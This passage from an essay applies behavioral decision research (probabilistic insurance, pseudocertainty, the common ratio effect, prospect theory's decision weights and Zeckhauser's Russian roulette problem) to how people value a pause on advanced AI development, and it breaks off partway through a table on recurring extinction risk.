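Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997), in *Probabilistic Insurance*, dropped the refund and asked people how much they would pay. They told 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a $125,000 house with a 1 in 200 chance of catching fire each year. The median student would pay at most $700 a year for full insurance. The students then considered a policy with a 1% chance that the company would not pay after a fire. The company would draw a two-digit number at random and refuse the claim if it matched the last two digits of the customer's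 social security number. The median student would pay at most $500 a year for this policy.

Under expected utility theory, the price should have fallen by about $7. When a risk is small, the amount people will pay to reduce it should be nearly proportional to the reduction, so a policy that removes 99% of the risk should be worth about 99% as much as one that removes all of it. Someone who is more afraid of losing the house will pay more for both policies, but the ratio between the two prices hardly changes. Wakker and colleagues checked this with 20 utility functions, including some in which an extra dollar matters 1,000 times as much after an uninsured loss, and none implied a price cut of more than 1.4%.

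The other surveys gave similar results, although for cars and investments the researchers supplied the price of full insurance:

| Respondents | What they insured | Full insurance | With 1% chance of non-payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 students | $125,000 house | $700 | $500 |
| The same students | $250,000 house | $1,300 | $900 |
| 144 students | Car | $100 | $70 |
| 75 money managers | International investment | $1,000 | $750 |

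A fire the company refused to cover would happen in only 1 year in 20,000. Such fires would cost the owner of the $125,000 house an average of $6.25 a year, but the students gave up $200 to avoid the risk. Some of them may have distrusted a company that settles claims by lottery, or expected to worry about the gap in their cover. Avoiding worry is a good reason to pay more, but the worry would have to be remarkably strong to account for the other $193.

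Even ordinary insurance is not certain to pay, because policies exclude some events and insurers can go bankrupt. Buyers seem not to think about this. The students demanded a large discount only after someone told them the probability that a claim would not be paid.

### Certainty that depends on a condition

Pseudocertainty is treating an outcome as certain when it is certain only if some uncertain condition holds. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it by giving each of three groups a different version of a choice. One participant in ten played for real money.

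| Version | Number of people | Chose the $30 option |
|---|---|---|
| $30 for sure, or an 80% chance of $45 | 77 | 78% |
| Two-stage game: a 75% chance of leaving with nothing, and otherwise the same choice as above | 85 | 74% |
| A 25% chance of $30, or a 20% chance of $45 | 81 | 42% |

Participants in the two-stage game had to choose before they knew whether they would reach the second stage. The "sure" $30 was therefore a 25% chance of $30, and the gamble was a 20% chance of $45, as in the last version. But people answered almost as if the $30 were guaranteed. They seem to have ignored the first stage, which was the same whatever they chose, and compared only the second-stage options. Kahneman and Tversky found the same thing in 1979 with larger, imaginary sums, when 78% of 141 people chose the 3,000 that was certain only if they reached the second stage.

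Another 205 people answered all three versions without payment. About 76% chose consistently in the plain choice and the two-stage game, but only 49% did so in the two-stage game and the last version, even though those two offer the same chances of the same prizes.

A defender of the certainty effect also has to explain people's answers in the two-stage game. Suppose someone would take the sure $30 in the plain choice but prefers a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. Their answer in the two-stage game must be inconsistent with one of these preferences. If they choose the gamble, they are planning to take it at the second stage while knowing that, once there, they would prefer the sure $30. If they choose the $30, they are reversing their preference between the same chances and prizes because the options are described differently. Most people did the second, which is harder to defend.

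The effect can make the same protection look better or worse depending on how it is described. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (1985), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported an experiment in which college students read about a disease that would strike 20% of the population. Half the students read about a vaccine that protected half the people who took it. The others read that the disease had two strains, each of which would strike 10% of the population, and that the vaccine gave complete protection against one strain and none against the other. In both versions, the vaccine cut a person's risk from 20% to 10%, but 57% of the students who read the two-strain version said they would get the vaccine, compared with 40% of those who read the other.

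Some of that difference may come from trust, since a vaccine that fails half the people who take it may sound badly made. Some of it probably also arises because people don't work out the vaccine's overall effectiveness. *Numeracy, Pseudocertainty, and the 100% Effect* (Silverstein, Bjälkebring and colleagues, 2019) reports later vaccine studies in which adding a picture of the risk weakened the pseudocertainty effect among people with both strong and weak math skills. Stating the vaccine's overall effectiveness weakened it among people with stronger skills.

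Tversky and Kahneman made a similar point about insurance that covers fire but not flood. An insurer can describe it as full protection against fire or as a reduction in the overall chance of losing one's property. They expected the policy to sell better under the first description. Much real protection is conditional in this way, including the protection offered by a pause that binds only some developers.

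### How often the effect appears

Economists call reversals like the one between 3,000 and 4,000 the common ratio effect, because the researcher divides both probabilities by the same number. A review by Blavatskyy and colleagues (2023) covered 143 such experiments with almost 15,000 participants. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reanalyzed the data. On average, 67% of participants chose the sure option, and 48% chose the corresponding option after the probabilities were reduced. The share fell in 79% of the experiments.

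McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) argued that random slips could produce much of this fall. Suppose everyone in a group prefers the sure 3,000, but 20% choose the gamble by accident. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. If slips are as large as before and follow a bell curve, the share choosing the smaller prize falls from 80% to about 58%. The group appears to show a certainty effect, even though everyone's preferences satisfy expected utility.

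Such slips push choices toward an even split but cannot turn a majority into a minority. Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore recommend a stricter test, which counts an experiment only if the majority switches sides. By this test, 41% of the 143 experiments show the common ratio effect and 7% show the reverse.

Noise can even reverse the majority's choice from one problem to the other if people differ enough. Suppose two-thirds of a group prefer the smaller prize in both problems, and always choose it when it is certain but choose at random when both options are uncertain. The other third always choose the larger, riskier prize. Then two-thirds of the group will choose the smaller prize when it is certain and only one-third when it is not, though no one's underlying preferences violate expected utility. A test that allows for every pattern of this kind can rarely reject expected utility,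 even when the effect is real. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 experiments on people who followed prospect theory, such a test detected a violation in 3 of them, and the stricter test in 9,727.

Individual answers are harder to explain as noise. If someone's true preferences satisfy expected utility, and they make errors independently on each problem no more than half the time, their two answers will conflict at most half the time. In Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais problem, 61% of the 72 respondents gave the conflicting pair of answers. If each respondent had the maximum 50% chance of doing so, a result that high would occur only about 4 times in 100. But Kahneman and Tversky chose their published problems as illustrations, so this pair of problems may be one of the more striking ones.

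McGranaghan and colleagues also asked people to state the amount that would make two options equally good, once when one option was a sure amount and once with both probabilities scaled down. Under expected utility, the two stated amounts should match. The pooled results showed no systematic common ratio effect, though individuals varied a lot. Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that averages of such answers can mislead. If each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, equal errors up and down in utility become unequal errors in dollars, so the two averages can differ without a common ratio effect or match despite one.

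The choice of prizes also matters. Earlier researchers mostly offered a sure amount between 75% and 100% of the gamble's average payoff, while McGranaghan and colleagues used a wider range. On the stricter test, 10% of their experiments show the effect and another 10% show the reverse. But we should expect a low rate even if people do overweight certainty. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated how an imaginary person who follows prospect theory would choose across 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. That person's choice reversed in only 10.5% of them, and in all of those the sure amount was within 20% of the gamble's average payoff. Extra weight on certainty changes choices that are already close, so it would make little difference to someone who thinks a catastrophe is reasonably likely and 1,000 times as bad as a pause.

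Two members of McGranaghan's team later helped to compare choices with prices in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026). The study found that people tend to be more cautious when they choose between a sure amount and a two-outcome gamble than when they price the same options. When both options were two-outcome gambles, there was no consistent difference. If that is right, the certainty effect should look larger in choices than in prices, which may explain part of the disagreement. But this is not a general rule, because people tended to be more cautious in their prices when the gamble had three outcomes.

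The work on noise raises the possibility that part of the measured certainty effect is neither a preference nor a mistake, because random slips can produce it in people who give certainty no extra weight.

### Preference or mistake

A government that respects people's wishes has some reason to provide certainty if they really care about it, but more reason to explain the numbers if they give it extra weight by mistake.

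Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to separate attitudes to risk from mistakes in valuing options by removing the risk. People priced sets of 100 boxes. In one set, for example, 90 boxes contained $25 each and 10 were empty. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box picked at random. In the "mirror" version, they would receive the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for this set. Pricing the mirror at anything else is a mistake, since it involves no risk. Yet people priced mirrors much as they priced lotteries, too low when most boxes were full and too high when most were empty. Those who misjudged the mirrors most also departed furthest from the average payoff in the lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake people make because the options are hard to value.

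Oprea did not test the common ratio effect, but the result is relevant to it because someone who undervalues a 90% chance of a gain will find a sure gain more attractive by comparison.

Critics replied that the experiment had confused people. Simonsohn wrote on the blog Data Colada that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. About 21% gave incoherent prices, such as pricing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. People who answer at random tend to name prices near the middle of the scale, which are too high for small chances and too low for large ones. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, the median price for mirrors was correct, but the median price for lotteries still followed prospect theory.

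Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that even among these participants, the average price for mirrors deviated from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts. The link between a person's errors on mirrors and on lotteries also remained. Both sides can be right about the data, because a typical participant who understood the task priced mirrors correctly, while a sizable minority made errors that mostly ran in the same direction. Difficulty therefore probably explains some of the usual pattern in lotteries, but it does not explain why careful participants treated lotteries and mirrors differently.

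Calling the pattern a mistake would not refute prospect theory. Wakker (2025) points out in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* that Kahneman and Tversky never claimed the pattern was rational. They wrote that departures from expected utility must have "normatively unacceptable consequences", and they expected people to correct their choices when they noticed an inconsistency. In Wakker's view, complexity helps explain why people misweight probabilities, and prospect theory still describes how they do it.

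The most direct test of whether the common ratio effect is a mistake comes from Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, a working paper whose authors also include Sprenger. They call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information and the person's own goals, but perfect ability to calculate, would choose differently. Using more than 4,000 participants and 74,000 decisions, they compared three ways of detecting such choices, which gave conflicting answers:

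- Checking whether people understood the task gave no sign that misunderstanding caused the common ratio effect. But the same check missed many clear mistakes in riskless tasks, so it may have missed some here.
- Asking people how confident they were pointed to a mistake in choices that did *not* show the effect. Low confidence turned out to be a poor guide, however, because people often reported it when they were nearly indifferent or feared bad luck.
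- Looking for the same pattern in riskless tasks, as Oprea did, suggested at first that the effect is a mistake. When Bernheim and colleagues made the absence of risk more obvious, or set aside the tasks that people had misunderstood, the effect became much weaker in the riskless tasks and remained strong in the risky ones.

These results weaken the argument from riskless tasks, since the effect depends largely on real risk. However, they do not prove that the effect is a considered preference, because people can understand every number in a problem and still weigh the numbers in a way they would reject on reflection.

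There is a stronger case that pseudocertainty is a mistake. A person can defend violating independence by saying that a guarantee has a value of its own, but it is much harder to defend wanting a vaccine more because a researcher has divided the disease into two strains. Tversky and Kahneman regarded pseudocertainty as the more basic failure because it violates the requirement that preferences should not depend on how someone describes the options.

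But either of two inconsistent choices could be the mistaken one. The students who were keener on the vaccine in the two-strain version may have overvalued complete protection against one strain, or the others may have undervalued a vaccine that halves the risk. Tversky and Kahneman admitted that they could not easily tell whether people overvalue eliminating a risk or undervalue reducing it. If people undervalue reduction, the remedy is to value measures that remove only part of a risk more highly, including safety rules short of a pause and pauses that give incomplete protection.

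## How prospect theory values reductions in risk

Prospect theory quantifies how people value both partial reductions in risk and certainty. In this theory, unlike in expected utility theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point rather than as final states, and they multiply each value by a decision weight, which may differ from the outcome's probability.

### Gains, losses and the reference point

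Kahneman and Tversky showed that the reference point matters by giving two groups the same choice in different words. In the first group, 70 people imagined receiving 1,000 pounds and then chose between another 500 for sure and an even chance of another 1,000. 84% took the sure 500. In the second group, 68 people imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000. 69% gambled. In both versions the sure option leaves a person with 1,500, and the gamble leaves them with either 1,000 or 2,000. People ignored the money they had just received and considered only what they might gain or lose from there.

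The reference point is usually a person's present situation, but it can also be something they expected. An employee whose paycheck is reduced by an unexpected tax feels a loss, even though the paycheck leaves them richer than the day before. A business owner who loses less than competitors in a slump may count a small loss as a gain.

The value function describes how much gains and losses of different sizes matter. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated it from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed each student a gamble and a series of sure amounts, and narrowed the range until it found a sure amount as good or as bad as the gamble. For the median student:

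- A gain of *x* dollars has a value of *x*^0.88.
- A loss of *x* dollars has a value of −2.25 × *x*^0.88.

Because the exponent is below 1, each further dollar matters a little less than the one before, so losing $200 is only 1.84 times as bad as losing $100. The 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. When students considered an even chance of losing $100 or winning some other amount, the median student wanted the win to be at least $202.

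### How much a reduction counts

Tversky and Kahneman fitted this formula to the decision weights for losses:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^0.69 / (*p*^0.69 + (1 − *p*)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

For a 5% risk, 0.05^0.69 is 0.1266 and 0.95^0.69 is 0.9652. They add up to 1.0918, which becomes 1.1357 when raised to the power 1/0.69. Dividing 0.1266 by 1.1357 gives a weight of 0.111, more than twice the probability. The same steps give the other weights:

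| Probability of the loss | 0% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision weight | 0 | 0.111 | 0.170 | 0.392 | 0.454 |

The weight is higher than the probability up to about 38% and lower from there on. But the value of a safety measure depends on how far it lowers the weight:

| Cut in risk | Percentage points removed | Fall in decision weight |
|---|---|---|
| From 5% to 0 | 5 | 0.111 |
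| From 10% to 5% | 5 | 0.059 |
| From 50% to 40% | 10 | 0.062 |

Eliminating a 5% risk counts about 1.9 times as much as cutting a 10% risk to 5%, although both prevent the same expected loss. It also counts for more than cutting a 50% risk to 40%, which prevents twice the expected loss. Halving a 10% risk removes only about a third of its weight, which is why the Stanford students turned down the insurance that covered half their losses for half the premium.

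Kahneman and Tversky illustrated the same point with a thought experiment by the economist Richard Zeckhauser. A person is forced to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver but can pay to have one bullet removed. Most people feel they would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three. This matches the formula, in which removing the only bullet lowers the weight of death by 0.231 and removing one of four lowers it by 0.110. Yet someone facing four bullets has more reason to pay, because they will probably die and have no use for the money.

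These weights alone do not produce the strong form of zero-risk bias. The weight always rises with the probability, so a person who adds up the chances of suffering the same harm from every cause will always prefer the lowest total. Even with prospect theory's weights, the family choosing between the boiler and the wiring would correctly choose the wiring if it considered the chance of a fire from any cause. It would choose the boiler only if it weighed the two risks separately. Similarly, a person could overvalue eliminating the risk from AI if they weighed it separately from the risks of pandemics and nuclear war, but not if they considered how likely civilization was to survive all three.

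In the 1992 version of the theory, an outcome's weight also depends on how it ranks. People first weight the chance of the worst outcome, then the chance of an outcome at least as bad as the second worst, and so on. Suppose advanced AI carries a 5% chance of human extinction and a separate 5% chance of a lesser disaster. Extinction gets a weight of 0.111. The 10% chance of either gets 0.170, which leaves 0.059 for the lesser disaster. If people think this way, they will give too little weight to moderate AI disasters compared with equally probable extreme ones.

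### Overweighting and overestimating

A person can give a 5% risk a weight of 0.111 without believing that its probability is 11.1%. Someone can agree that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and be equally willing to bet on either side, yet give a 50% chance of losing money a weight of 0.454.

Overestimating a risk and overweighting it can compound. Suppose the true risk of a loss is 5%, but a person thinks it is 10%. If they also weigh risks as the median student did, they give the loss a weight of 0.170. Telling them the true probability would lower the weight only to 0.111, not to 0.05. Barberis, in *The Psychology of Tail Events*, considers overestimation a mistake but is less sure about overweighting, because it is part of a person's preferences rather than their beliefs.

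Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people are overweighting a probability or overestimating it. People who buy insurance with a low deductible may overweight the chance of having to make a claim, or they may expect more accidents than they will have. The problem is worse for AI, because there is no record of past catastrophes that could show an estimate to be too high.

It is also unclear whether people overestimate the risk from AI. People often judge an event's probability by how easily they can recall examples of it. This leads them to overestimate dramatic causes of death that get heavy news coverage. Barberis suggests that it also led many people to underestimate the chance of a financial crisis before 2008, because few could remember one that had begun in similar conditions. Nobody can remember a real AI catastrophe, which could lower people's estimates of the risk,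 but many remember films about one, which could raise them.

### Very small probabilities

The formula gives a 1% risk a weight of 0.040 and a 0.1% risk a weight of 0.008, but neither figure is reliable. Tversky and Kahneman said that their formula fits well between 5% and 95%, and warned that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them. Kahneman and Tversky had given a reason for this in 1979. People simplify a choice before they evaluate it and may round a tiny probability down to zero, in which case no formula for weighting probabilities applies.

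The value and weighting functions together match the students' answers much better at a probability of 5% than at 1%. The median student thought that a 1% chance of losing $200 was about as bad as losing $3 for sure, and that a 1% chance of losing $400 was as bad as losing $14. The functions imply about $5 and $10. For a 5% chance of losing $100, they imply $8.26, and the median answer was $8.

The Greensboro shoppers' prices provide another test, at risks no higher than 15 in 10,000. The formula correctly predicts a certainty premium at these probabilities but underestimates its size. It implies that cutting the risk from 5 in 10,000 to zero should count about 1.6 times as much as cutting it from 10 to 5, but the shoppers offered at least four times as much. It also implies that cutting the risk from 10 to 5 should count for more than cutting it from 15 to 10, but the shoppers offered less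 for it.

People split into two groups when insuring against unlikely losses. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance. When the chance of losing $4 was 1%, some bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents. The same split appeared with a 1% chance of losing $40, and practice over 50 rounds did not remove it.

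Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, found a similar split with larger stakes. When they left the probability vague, fewer people refused to pay anything, and those willing to pay offered more. Worry predicted the offers much better than people's own probability estimates did. Making the vague probability 1,000 times higher had almost no effect on what people would pay.

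Estimates of the risk from AI are also vague. If people respond to them in the same way, moving someone's estimate from 0.01% to 10% might barely change their support for a pause, while making them more worried might change it a lot. Prospect theory therefore makes no single prediction about people who put the risk well below 5%. Some will round it down to zero and see no reason for a pause, and others will treat it as much larger than they say it is. Likewise, if a policy reduces the risk to 0.1%, some people will treat the remaining risk as much larger than that, while those who round it down will regard the policy as completely safe and may even give it the certainty premium.

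### Two reference points for one pause

Whether a pause looks like a loss depends on what people compare it with. If they compare it with today's world, a pause keeps things as they are, while proceeding is a gamble that might bring cures and economic growth but might also destroy what they already have. People who instead compare it with a future that has those cures and that growth see a pause as a sure loss and proceeding as a chance to avoid it.

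A simplified example shows that this can reverse the choice. Suppose proceeding has a 95% chance of bringing benefits worth 1 unit and a 5% chance of a catastrophe that leaves the world 8 units worse off than today. A pause brings neither the benefits nor any risk. For gains, Tversky and Kahneman's formula uses 0.61 in place of 0.69, which gives a 95% chance a weight of 0.793. The table shows the value of each outcome multiplied by its decision weight:

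| | Measured from today's world | Measured from a future with cures and growth |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No change: 0 | Sure loss of 1 unit: −2.25 |
| Proceeding, if it goes well | Gain of 1 unit: +0.79 | No change: 0 |
| Proceeding, if it ends in catastrophe | Loss of 8 units: −1.56 | Loss of 9 units: −1.73 |
| Proceeding, total | −0.77 | −1.73 |
| Better option | Pausing | Proceeding |

If the units measure utility, proceeding is better by 0.55 units on average, whichever reference point a person uses.

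Loss aversion causes the reversal. When outcomes are measured from today's world, the factor of 2.25 applies to the catastrophe but not to the benefits that a pause would give up. Without this factor, proceeding would have a slightly higher value than pausing. When outcomes are measured from the future, the factor applies to both the catastrophe and the lost benefits, so it doesn't affect the choice.

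But the reference point matters only when the choice is fairly close. If the catastrophe were 100 units worse than today, pausing would be better in both columns. People gamble to avoid a sure loss mainly when the possible loss is likely or not much larger than the sure one. The median student thought a 95% chance of losing $100 was only as bad as losing $84 for sure, and so would rather take the gamble than lose its average of $95 for sure. When the possible loss was both unlikely and far larger than the sure one, people became cautious. Kahneman and Tversky found that 83% of 72 people would rather lose 5 pounds for sure than face a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000. A person can therefore see a pause as a loss and still want one, just as people buy insurance even though they dislike paying for it.

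The case for gambling is stronger for someone with a fatal illness who has come to count on a cure. If a pause made their own death nearly certain, they would personally have little more to lose in a catastrophe. Everyone else could still lose a great deal, so the same person might choose differently when voting on behalf of the country.

Both reference points appear in the public debate. When Londoño argues that a pause would mean losing medical breakthroughs, he counts as losses things that nobody has yet. Someone who wants a pause to protect the lives people have now is measuring from today. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that no formal theory predicts which reference point a person will adopt. Without evidence about which one people use, prospect theory can explain support for a pause or opposition to it, but cannot predict either.

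### What happens when descriptions are complete

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example of a shifting reference point is a 1981 problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When a program is described as saving 200 people for sure, most people prefer it to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same program is described as one in which 400 people will die, most prefer the gamble. Neither description includes both the 200 survivors and the 400 deaths.

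DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested how much the omissions matter. In scenarios about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, 1,697 American adults chose between a sure option and an all-or-nothing gamble with the same average result.

| Description | Chose the gamble, gain wording | Chose the gamble, loss wording | Difference, percentage points |
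|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, with part of the sure outcome missing | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 |
| Complete | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 |

Complete descriptions removed more than half of the difference. Most earlier studies found that they removed all of it, but those studies were typically small. In this one, 477 people saw the complete descriptions. The result also matches what DeKay and Dou found in 2024.

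Choices depended more on which side of each option was omitted than on whether the options were described as gains or losses. In the gain wording, 11.3% of people chose the gamble when they read only the good side of the sure option and the bad side of the gamble, compared with 62.0% when they read only the opposite sides. Prospect theory cannot explain this difference because it does not specify what people infer about the missing half. DeKay's results fit better with a simpler explanation, that people respond to how positive or negative each description sounds.

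This weakens the idea that people will gamble on AI once they see a pause as a loss. Given complete descriptions of the options, about 65% of people chose the sure loss. A campaign that mentions only the treatments a pause would delay, or only the danger of proceeding, may gain support by leaving out the other. A pollster could remove much of this effect by stating the benefits and harms of both options.

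The gambles in DeKay's study had a 25% to 50% chance of the better outcome. *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect* reports that wording matters less when the probabilities are extreme, such as 1% or 99%. Wording may therefore matter less to someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% than to someone who puts it at 40%.

### Learning about a risk from experience

People in all these studies read the probabilities. When people have to learn them by trying the options, they often choose as if they gave rare events too little weight. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) gives the example of a choice between losing 3 for sure and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people who read the probabilities accept the sure loss, while most who learn by drawing sample outcomes on a computer take the gamble. Across many such experiments, when the rare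 event had a probability of 5% or less, people made choices that underweighted it 13.3 percentage points more often when they learned from experience than when they read a description.

One reason is that a short run of experience often contains no rare events. If a vaccine causes a seizure in 2 of every 10,000 children, a doctor would have to vaccinate 3,466 children to have an even chance of seeing one. A doctor who has never seen a seizure may underestimate the risk rather than underweight it. But Barberis notes that small samples don't explain the whole difference. A difference in choices also doesn't mean that people's decision weights have reversed. *Experience and rationality under risk* points out that the researchers who first described the gap mostly compared choices rather than measuring weighting functions.

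Experience can also have the opposite effect after something goes badly wrong. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study of young drivers who braked and turned less sharply for at least two months after a severe crash. Their risky driving then increased again, though not to its earlier level. If public opinion works similarly, a serious AI accident could raise support for a pause, but that effect could fade as months passed without another accident.

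Most people have only used AI systems that have not caused a catastrophe. This could make them discount warnings, as seems to happen among the nearly 800,000 people who live in the danger zone around Mount Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944. Hertwig and Wulff report that a warning carries more weight before people have had safe experiences than after. But safe experience with today's systems is weak evidence about much more capable ones, and nobody has reliable statistics to use instead. Hertwig and Wulff say that research comparing description with experience offers no guidance for risks that people can't learn about through either.

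### Money gambles and extinction

All the numbers in the value and weighting functions come from choices about money. The largest loss that Tversky and Kahneman used for these estimates was $400, and it was hypothetical, since each student received a flat $25. High stakes alone probably don't remove the overweighting. In a study by Kachelmeier and Shehata that Tversky and Kahneman discuss, students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session, and they still priced a 5% chance of winning at three times its average payoff. But that study tested gains, and choices about even large sums of money are a poor guide to choices that risk everyone's life.

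The value function is especially hard to extend. If the exponent of 0.88 held at every scale, a loss 1,000 times as large as another would be only about 437 times as bad. Someone who applied this figure to AI would discount the badness of a catastrophe by more than half, based only on how students felt about a few hundred dollars. Kahneman and Tversky expected the pattern to break down for losses a person could not tolerate. They thought people might become sharply more averse to a loss as it came close to forcing them to sell their home. If extinction has a similar effect, people will be more cautious than the formula implies, and their caution will come from how bad they think extinction is rather than from extra weight on certainty.

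*Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect* (Manghi and Di Cagno, 2026) begins to apply the 1992 theory to rare, severe losses, using each person's own weights and sensitivity to losses to measure how they perceive catastrophic risk. Until someone does the same for AI policy, we can take the weight of 0.111 for a 5% risk as a sign that people value eliminating a risk more than an equal reduction that leaves some risk, but not as an estimate of how much more they would value eliminating the risk from AI.

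## When eliminating a risk is worth paying extra

In Zeckhauser's Russian roulette problem, most people would pay more to remove the only bullet from a revolver than to remove one of four. Under expected utility theory, they should pay more to remove one of four if money is worthless to the dead. On the same assumption, going from four bullets to three is worth exactly as much as going from two to none. If the theory is right, the strong and common preference for zero risk is a mistake here. But eliminating a risk can still be worth paying extra for when it brings other benefits, when the danger recurs, or when expected utility theory is too strict.

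### The price of a bullet

Suppose dying has a utility of 0, surviving without paying has a utility of 1, and surviving after paying to remove a bullet has a utility of *u*. The player should pay at most the price at which paying and refusing are equally good. For removing one of four bullets, 3/6 × *u* = 2/6 at that price, so *u* is 2/3.

| Bullets removed | Chance of surviving, if the player refuses | Chance of surviving, if the player pays | *u* at the highest price |
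|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 5/6 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Both of two | 4/6 | 1 | 2/3 |
| One of four | 2/6 | 3/6 | 2/3 |

A lower *u* means a higher price, so the player should pay least to remove the only bullet. Half of the players who go from four bullets to three will die anyway, and they are no worse off for having paid.

The economist Landsburg (2011), in *Another Rationality Test*, reached the same result without algebra:

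1. Removing both bullets from a six-chamber gun is worth as much as removing the only bullet from a three-chamber gun. Either way, a 1/3 chance of death falls to zero.
2. Now suppose the captors first toss a coin and shoot the player if it lands tails. The player's choice matters only if it lands heads, and then the player faces the same three-chamber gun. The price should therefore stay the same.
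3. The coin toss and the three-chamber gun together give the same chances as a six-chamber gun with four bullets, three of which are not for sale.

The second step relies on the independence axiom. Landsburg gave the usual answer at first, and attributed this mostly to poor judgment rather than a flaw in the argument. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey also sided with expected utility theory and regarded the usual answer as a failure of nerve rather than intellect.

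The prices change if the player cares about heirs. Suppose that surviving is worth $1 million to the player and that every dollar matters equally. The highest prices then depend on how much a dollar matters to the player if they die, compared with how much it matters if they live:

| A dollar left at death matters | The only bullet | Both of two | One of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $166,667 | $333,333 | $333,333 |
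| Half as much | $166,667 | $333,333 | $222,222 |
| Just as much | $166,667 | $333,333 | $166,667 |
| Twice as much | $166,667 | $333,333 | $111,111 |

Any concern for heirs makes it reasonable to pay more to remove both of two bullets than to remove one of four. But paying more to remove a single bullet than to remove one of four is reasonable only if a dollar matters more when the player dies than when the player survives. That could be true of a parent whose children would lose the parent's income. A survey that only asks for prices can't distinguish such a parent from someone who puts too much weight on reducing a risk to zero.

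Another defense of the usual answer counts relief as part of the outcome, so surviving a gun with four bullets may be better than surviving a gun with one. But relief can easily count against the usual answer. A player who goes from four bullets to three and survives still feels the relief of surviving three, while a player who removes the only bullet gets no such relief because the gun is empty. If each bullet adds the same amount of relief, going from four to three becomes even more valuable compared with removing the only bullet.

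The remaining option is to reject the step with the coin toss. Someone could do so by holding that chances matter in themselves, and that making probable survival certain is worth more than a proportional improvement from a lower starting point. But a person with this preference may pay more by waiting. Suppose a player would pay up to $300,000 to empty the three-chamber gun, but only $200,000 if the coin toss is still to come. Before the toss, the captors offer to empty it for $220,000, and the player refuses. The coin lands heads, the captors raise the price to $280,000, and the player accepts. Taking the first offer would have left the player $60,000 richer after heads and no worse off after tails.

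A player who foresees the second offer can avoid this loss by accepting the first. But they then pay more than they would have if the first offer had been the only one, and they choose just as someone who obeys the independence axiom would.

### Relief, monitoring and clear limits

Worry can justify only a small part of the price in Zeckhauser's game, because the danger is over in seconds. But a family beside a leaking landfill may worry for decades, and if only a complete clean-up would end the worry, that relief is a real benefit. The size of the benefit still needs evidence, since the Greensboro shoppers paid no significant extra amount for a risk-free product. And if people are worried because they overestimate the remaining risk, explaining the figures may relieve them at much lower cost than removing the last of the waste.

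Eliminating a risk can also make continuing precautions unnecessary. Suppose removing the last 5% of the waste costs $2 million but lets the town stop testing its water, which would otherwise cost $100,000 a year for 30 years. Ignoring interest, removing that waste saves $1 million, even without counting the illnesses it prevents. On a much larger scale, the eradication of smallpox in the 1970s let countries stop vaccinating children against the disease, which a 99% fall in cases would not have done.

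A limit of zero may also prevent disputes. If a town allows 5 parts per billion of a chemical in its water, people can ask why it doesn't allow 4 or 6, and a company just above the limit has a reason to challenge every measurement. Zero is easier to agree on, although someone must still decide how small a trace the tests should detect.

Relief, savings on monitoring and fewer disputes all have some value. An expected utility calculation can include them like any other outcome, without giving extra weight to zero risk.

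When a risk only appears to be eliminated, some of these benefits can remain while others become harms. People feel relieved as long as they believe the danger is gone, though discovering the truth may leave them more worried than before. Stopping the water tests becomes dangerous because the town may learn about the remaining leak only when people fall ill, so in this case wrongly believing the risk is zero is worse than everyone knowing that a small risk remains.

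The advantage of a clear limit holds up better, because a rule can forbid an activity completely without eliminating the risk. A ban on dumping is easy to understand even if old waste still leaks. Similarly, governments might find a ban on training AI above a stated amount of computing power easier to enforce than a limit on the risk from each model, even though some risk would remain. But they would still have to agree on the amount and keep watching for secret projects.

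### One-off and recurring risks

Suppose the captors now make the player spin the cylinder and pull the trigger every day. The player survives an average of half a pull before the fatal one with four bullets, one pull with three bullets, and five pulls with one bullet. With an empty gun, the player is never shot. If the player can remove a bullet permanently, the usual answer to Zeckhauser's question is therefore right, because going from one bullet to none adds far more life than going from four to three. People who give that answer may be applying a rule that suits dangers they expect to face again.

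The same calculation applies to human extinction. Let *r* be the risk in each century, and suppose it never changes. The chance of surviving one more century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up all these chances gives the expected number of further centuries:

(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*)/*r*

| Risk per century | Expected further centuries | Gain from permanently removing one more percentage point |
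|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.26 centuries |
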